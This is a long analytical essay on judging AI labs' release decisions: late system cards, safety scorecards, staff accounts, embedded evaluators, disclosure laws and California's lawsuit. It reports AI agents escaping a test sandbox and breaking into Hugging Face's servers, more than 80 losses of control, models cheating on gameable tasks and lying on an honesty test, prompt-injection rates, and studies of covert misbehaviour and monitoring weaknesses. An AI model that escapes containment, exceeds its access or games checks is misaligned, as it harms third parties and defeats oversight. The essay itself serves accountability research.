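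Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Hendrycks was in a position to know, so his statement is a good reason not to write that Grok 4 was untested.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It was the company's first, and it came out together with xAI's Risk Management Framework, according to the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The card covers the versions then "now available to our customers". By that time xAI had put a policy on refusing dangerous requests, a warning about jailbreaks and an instruction to be honest into the system prompt, and it credited these with large improvements. It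 did not say when it had added them or how the model scored without them. Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request in the August tests, but that does not establish how it behaved on 9 July.

The Grok 4 model card also gives no date for xAI's filters against a more serious danger, help with biological weapons. xAI said it had deployed them because of the model's strength in biology. The web version scored 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against 22% for human experts. If the filters were working on launch day, xAI's failure was mostly one of disclosure. If xAI added them in August, paying customers had six weeks with an unusually capable biology assistant and only weaker protections.

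Outsiders also cannot tell from the framework what standard xAI applied in July. On the MASK honesty test, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time when instructed to be honest, which met xAI's limit of below 50%. But xAI published that limit in August, after the model went on sale.

xAI dealt with some faults quickly. After the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. Within eight days of the launch xAI said it had changed the model's instructions, and it published the new ones. Such publication helps outsiders, but it can mislead them if it is incomplete. Willison had examined xAI's published instructions for the cause of the antisemitic outburst, and then had to add an update on 12 July because the company blamed a different set.

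The best outside evidence about the product comes from Microsoft, which tested Grok 4 before offering it to its cloud customers. Microsoft found that Grok 4 posed a higher risk of harmful content than other models it sold in the same way, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft had a commercial reason to play this down, so its warning deserves some weight, although it did not say when it ran the tests.

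### Have the two companies changed?

Both companies published safety documents much sooner for their next models.

| Model | Launch | System card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |

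Willison linked to the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested the model's safety before release, which it had not said of Grok 4. Criticism may have prompted the change, or the companies may have been preparing for new disclosure laws. In December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework to comply with California's new disclosure law.

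Whether the system card for a later Grok model was on time depends on which release counts as the launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists 14 April as the date of general availability on its platform, which would make the card a week early. But xAI noted in the card that the model was already available in its own apps, so the card may have been late for ordinary users.

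xAI also told readers more about which version it had tested. It gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 and ran its own tests on the final version unless it stated otherwise.

Anyone who had kept the Grok 4 card could also see that Grok 4.20 did worse on two safety tests, which xAI did not point out. Prompt-injection attacks succeeded in 2% of tests against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. The share of harmful tasks that the model carried out as an agent rose from 14% to 30%. In the new card, xAI compared the two models on honesty, where the rate of lying had fallen from 43% to 27%, but gave no Grok 4 figures for the other two tests. The results may not be comparable, because Grok 4 had a protective system prompt and the new card does not specify whether Grok 4.20 had one. A customer planning to connect Grok to its email has reason to ask xAI whether it did.

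### Scorecards and what they reward

Several organisations do this checking for many companies at once. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the safety campaigner Max Tegmark, wants to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent a survey to nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

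| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | No |

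The experts criticised even the leaders for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Critics object that such scorecards reward publication more than safety. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made this complaint about an earlier transparency index from Stanford University. It argued that the index gave significant weight to long documents of little use to researchers, and gave GPT-4 half the points for its methods and basic facts although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model.

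The 2026 grades give the objection some support. Each of the three leading companies got its best grade for sharing information, and the five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. The indicators included answering the survey and endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall reflects worse practice.

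However, leaving out the letter grades for information sharing does not change the order of the first four companies or the last three. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions. The experts judged testing and safety frameworks largely from published documents too, which is a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, must assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. A company that tests thoroughly in secret therefore looks much like one that does not test. This is unfair to the company that tests, but it can fix the problem by publishing its results.

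Scorecards based on behaviour avoid part of this difficulty. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, recently launched a tracker that runs 17 tests on the models themselves, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. On tasks where a model could score well without doing the work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection best. A customer who cares about only one of these faults couldn't see that difference in a single overall grade.

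The tracker has a potential conflict of interest because Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings. Even a good test of a finished model measures the result of a release decision, so it cannot show whether managers gave their own testers enough time.

### Leaks, resignations and staff accounts

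Former employees and leakers can describe things that companies rarely publish, such as who objected to a launch and how hard staff worked to meet a deadline. The *Financial Times* report on shortened testing at OpenAI depended on these sources. They are not a representative sample. Someone who left angry has more reason to talk than someone who still owns shares or hopes to return. Reporters also choose among sources, and a team that finished its tests on time is not very newsworthy.

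Legal agreements also affect who speaks. In its index, the institute criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that prevents a former employee from disparaging the company. Silence from Meta's other former staff is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, joined OpenAI in May 2024, left about a year later and published *Reflections on OpenAI* on his website, calv.info, on 15 July 2025. He wrote that he did not leave over a personal quarrel and that everyone he had met was trying to do the right thing. His account is useful partly because he liked working there and so had less reason than a critic to exaggerate the company's haste.

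In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent during 2025, and by February staff felt pressure to release it. A team of about 17 people then took Codex from the first line of code to public launch in seven weeks. French-Owen, who helped build it, worked until 11 or midnight on most nights and through most weekends "because every week counted". The night before the launch, five team members stayed up until four in the morning installing the software. He also recalled that OpenAI paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic, and measured everything by the number of Pro subscriptions.

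This is good evidence of commercial pressure on a product team, but French-Owen does not describe the team skipping or shortening any safety test. He credits the speed to an experienced group that built on other teams' work. A small team can write software in seven weeks while safety staff test the underlying model on a separate schedule. To connect the sprint with a safety failure, a reporter would need to know when testers got Codex, what they asked for and whether anyone refused their requests.

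He wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection, and less on AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. Most of this work was unpublished, he said, and he thought OpenAI should release more of it. If he is right, outsiders who judge the company only by what it publishes will underestimate how much safety work it does. They still cannot tell whether the unpublished work was any good or changed any launch.

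He also described OpenAI as very secretive, with separate internal channels for people with different permissions, and called his account "my little window". His evidence on the Codex sprint is strong because he saw it himself, but he was in a much weaker position to estimate how much safety work the whole company left unpublished.

A reporter can corroborate an account like this by separating what the witness saw from what they heard from colleagues, then looking for a dated document or a second person who was there. Two articles that quote the same former employee count as one source. If the company disputes only the interpretation, as OpenAI did when it defended its shorter tests as more efficient, the underlying fact is probably true.

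### What the public record can settle

Public records can prove that something happened by a certain date. Grok 4's first system card is dated 42 days after xAI began selling the model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is dated 22 days after Google released it to the public. Saved copies can also prove that a company changed a rule, corrected a result or tested a different version from the one it sold. A company cannot rebut this evidence by saying it meant well, because none of it depends on motives.

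Public records can suggest but not prove that a company hurried because of a competitor. A single late system card could have many other causes, such as a slow legal review. The evidence is stronger if the company's cards are repeatedly late, but only when a rival is about to launch. A staff member's account of pressure during the same weeks would make it much stronger, provided that person knew about the testing as well as the deadline.

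Without a company's help, outsiders cannot learn what its unpublished tests found, which warnings its managers saw or what they said when they approved a launch. Outsiders also cannot observe what would have happened without commercial pressure. Comparing a company's busy months with its quiet ones may help a little, but the models differ each time and leading labs have few quiet months. Even Google's records might not show whether it would have published the Gemini model card on launch day if OpenAI had not been about to release o3.

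## What takes inside access: audits, disclosure laws and lawsuits

A release decision leaves records inside a company that outsiders rarely see. Test results left out of the system card would show what managers knew about a model's faults. Meeting notes and chat messages would show what reasons they gave for the launch date. Written objections and the replies to them would show whether anyone overruled a tester and why. Budgets would show how many people and how much computing power the safety teams requested and received. Companies occasionally publish some of this information. Anthropic, for example, said safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July, but readers can't tell how much its safety staff had requested.

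Any one of these records can mislead. A tester's objection may have been mistaken, and a manager may cite "safety" in a memo about a launch that was delayed by a chip shortage. The records are much harder to misinterpret when read together in date order. Outsiders can see them if the company agrees, a law requires disclosure, or a court orders it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which builds tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The main terms below come from the assessors' announcements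 and from the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
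| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases, for six weeks | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
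| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI and follow models through training, evaluation and internal use. This is a great improvement on the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions weaken its case.

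The rules on conversations are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that anyone else who approaches the assessors has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if a tester said that a manager had cut an evaluation short to meet a launch date, Apollo would have to find a document that proved it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, the public might learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

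Such a rule makes sense because an employee may be repeating gossip. AI companies also worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But the clearest evidence of the arguments before a launch is often in conversations, and the rule makes that evidence the hardest to use.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. The unredacted report goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body that can halt a release, and Transluce can take disputes there too.

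The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the study of release decisions. If OpenAI cancelled another model, as it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could report the model's problems to the committee but not to the public. The public would see results only for models that OpenAI chose to release.

### Who pays, and who is invited back

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that the amount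 never depends on the results.

Money is probably a smaller worry than access. An evaluator that refuses every fee still needs the company's permission to come back, and it might not be invited again after a harsh report. Goodfire is in the most awkward position of the four. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

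The new terms are still better than the old ones. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. They also made the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now explain why a report is thin, which a tester bound by such a contract might be unable to do.

Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise instead. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI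 replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were more scathing. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. thezvi wrote that OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the company had good grounds, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

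None of the four assessments examines a launch. thezvi, who welcomed them as a first step, pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either. The closest is a follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks. It will study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce has not yet settled the details with OpenAI. This second study could matter more than the first, because managers might ignore the results of even excellent tests.

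OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). This is standard and sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if assessors find that a company rushed a test, there may be nothing to patch, and the delay mainly helps the company.

### What METR could say about Anthropic

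METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can learn a lot from inside a lab, though little of it may reach readers. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

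METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, though, and people are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity.

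Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It let METR state its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much was withheld. METR said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

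Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk giving rivals a roadmap. The second reason is a real safety argument, because a faster race leaves everyone less time for precautions. But a company protecting its lead would want the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more.

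METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR judged that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating progress, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

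METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing were too weak to support much of a conclusion about overall risk. Few readers of the February report could have made that criticism with as much authority, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

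Anthropic redacted nothing from a third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms were worse on paper than those of November, since they let Anthropic veto the whole publication. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they saw far less confidential information than the November team. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but it also gives the company more reasons to withhold them.

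Both companies have since moved towards longer stays. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment in October but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That month at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

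### A voluntary accord

ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitment, under the White House accord of late September, to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that withdrew its assessors would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which went further. A company that has made two voluntary promises can choose to be measured against the easier one. Such promises may still have legal consequences, because consumer law in many places forbids businesses to mislead the public about what they do. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on that idea.

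### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to require safety disclosures from the largest AI developers. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for makers of the most powerful models. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

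| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A summary of the training data |
| Given to officials | Summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
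| Enforced by | California's attorney general | The European Commission |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it does not have to publish the records of any particular decision. Developers must also publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule today, if the model were big enough to count. In their reports, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

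The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A plugin that leaked people's email would not qualify. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided they describe what they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, which could prove to be one of the law's more useful provisions, since investigators could still read it years later.

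SB 53 comes closest to revealing overruled objections through its whistleblower protection. A company may not punish employees for telling the attorney general that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so a product engineer who saw a manager shorten a test to meet a deadline might not qualify.

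The Commission has more extensive powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company that supplies false or misleading information. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time the model reaches the European market. In it they must justify their view that the remaining risk is acceptable. These reports are the closest thing in either system to an official record of a release decision, but the public sees at most a summary of them.

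The Act is weaker before a launch because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Companies might argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover an accident in testing. SB 53 covers models in internal use, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. An AI system could break into another company's servers without the incident falling into either category.

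The penalties differ a lot in size. At its November rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so SB 53's fine mostly serves to put a breach on the record, though a company about to sell shares may care about that too. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be $1.5 billion. Neither system has much of a track record yet. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and when California sued OpenAI in November, it sought penalties under an older and much broader law.

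### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and data, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

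The attack arose in testing, before any customer could use the system, so even a perfect check at public release would have come too late. Some officials have nonetheless described it as the result of a launch. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from Pennsylvania's Attorney General on behalf of 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, though OpenAI had not released it in the ordinary sense.

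OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reported that they began with two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI had given them access quickly, but six days were not enough for three people to read all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

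### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

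The suit makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models and by allowing its agents into other organisations' systems. The state also argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or threatens a considerable number of people, and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

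California could win on both claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI put growth first. A court would decide whether the company misled the public mainly by comparing what it said with what it did, and would decide whether it created a nuisance by looking at the danger and OpenAI's part in creating it. Evidence of a motive would make the state's story more convincing, so its lawyers have good reason to look for it. But a verdict against OpenAI would not by itself confirm Bonta's account of the company's culture.

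IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are losses of control that the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. A company that keeps thorough records of its failures and hands them over will look worse in a complaint than one that never counted them. If courts and the press ignore this, they will encourage other developers to keep poorer records.

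The two sides disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said then that it looked forward to working with the office and would provide information about the attack and its response. When Bonta sued six weeks later, his office said that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about such incidents and that their full extent was therefore unknown.

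Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Both accounts of the company's openness could be true, because a technical report can explain exactly how agents escaped from a sandbox without revealing who approved the test, what warnings they had, or whether a deadline affected the decision.

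California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits it gained through misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, so if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts applying this law have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled, which could make the total far higher. Even so, the court order is probably the greater threat, since it could govern how OpenAI tests every future model.

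No court has ruled on any of this. If OpenAI's early attempts to have the case dismissed fail, it will reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman had already revealed the safety committee's two requests for a delay.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Agreed access | Disclosure laws | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
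| Independence | The company helps set the scope and can redact | Legislators set the duties, but the company writes most of the documents | An opponent asks the questions and a judge settles disputes |
| Speed | Weeks or months, sometimes before a launch | By the launch date, or within days of a serious incident | Usually years |
| Depth | Deep on models, so far shallow on decisions | Mostly summaries, unless officials ask for more | Potentially emails, drafts and sworn testimony |
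| What the public sees | Conclusions, with gaps that the evaluator may describe | Frameworks and model reports | The allegations at once, the evidence perhaps much later |

Of the three, only access that the company agrees to is likely to prevent a bad launch, because evaluators can work inside the company while it still has time to act. It is also the easiest for the company to limit. In a lawsuit, OpenAI can't choose which of its employees California's lawyers will question, but by the time those employees testify, customers will be using models that did not exist when the dispute began.

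Lawsuits give a biased picture because each side looks for documents that help its case, and neither sets out to describe the company's normal practice. Courts often seal commercial secrets, and if the parties settle, most of the evidence may never become public. Disclosure laws produce less interesting documents than audits or lawsuits do, but they apply to careful and careless companies alike, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

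Audits, disclosure laws and lawsuits are more useful together than the comparison suggests. SB 53 requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions of what they publish, which a later investigator could ask to see. If an evaluator reports that a company refused to share certain files, a regulator knows where to look. A lawsuit, or the fear of one, gives a company a reason to let evaluators in, though it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep doubts about a launch out of writing.

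### What an audit of a launch would have to examine

An auditor who wanted to know whether commercial pressure had weakened a particular release would have to study the decision as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra would be a good subject. Apollo had three days with it, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time for some of its tests, but the reasons aren't public. An auditor would find out who decided how long the testers had, whether they had asked for more time, what answer they got, and whether engineers were still changing the model until the last moment or had finished it two weeks earlier.

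An auditor would begin with the launch schedule. Managers usually set a launch date early, and each later change should have a recorded reason. The auditor would compare those changes with the dates of the test results, rivals' known plans and the company's revenue forecasts. If the company moved a launch forward the day after a competitor's announcement and dropped a planned test the same afternoon, that would be strong evidence of commercial pressure. If it had dropped the test a month earlier because an easier one covered the same danger, the announcement would not explain the decision to drop it.

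The auditor would also need every written objection to the launch, the reply to each, and freedom to interview the objectors without a manager choosing which ones. Access to internal messages matters because those from the week before a formal approval memo may show which arguments persuaded the people who signed it, and not just the arguments they were willing to sign. Records of the staff and computing power that safety teams requested and did not get would show whether pressure had weakened safety work much earlier, by leaving the teams too few people to find a fault in time.

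The auditor should also choose which launches to examine, because the company will offer its best and critics will pick the disasters. A fair sample would include routine launches, a model the company delayed, and one it cancelled, since the same executives may have treated similar evidence differently when less money was at stake. Transluce's terms would keep the cancelled model out of any public report.

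Companies might ease much of the conflict over secrecy by publishing documents later instead of redacting them permanently. Anthropic earns most of its money from its newest models, so a memo about when to launch one would be worth little to a rival after a year or two. Training methods stay valuable for longer, and a company could reasonably keep those secret. But companies could disclose their reasons for a launch date without teaching anyone how to build a model.

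Some launches may leave almost no record because two executives decided by phone. An auditor should report the lack of records as a failing in itself. OpenAI already has to record its safety advisers' reasoning, and it is reasonable to expect an executive who overrules them to write down why.
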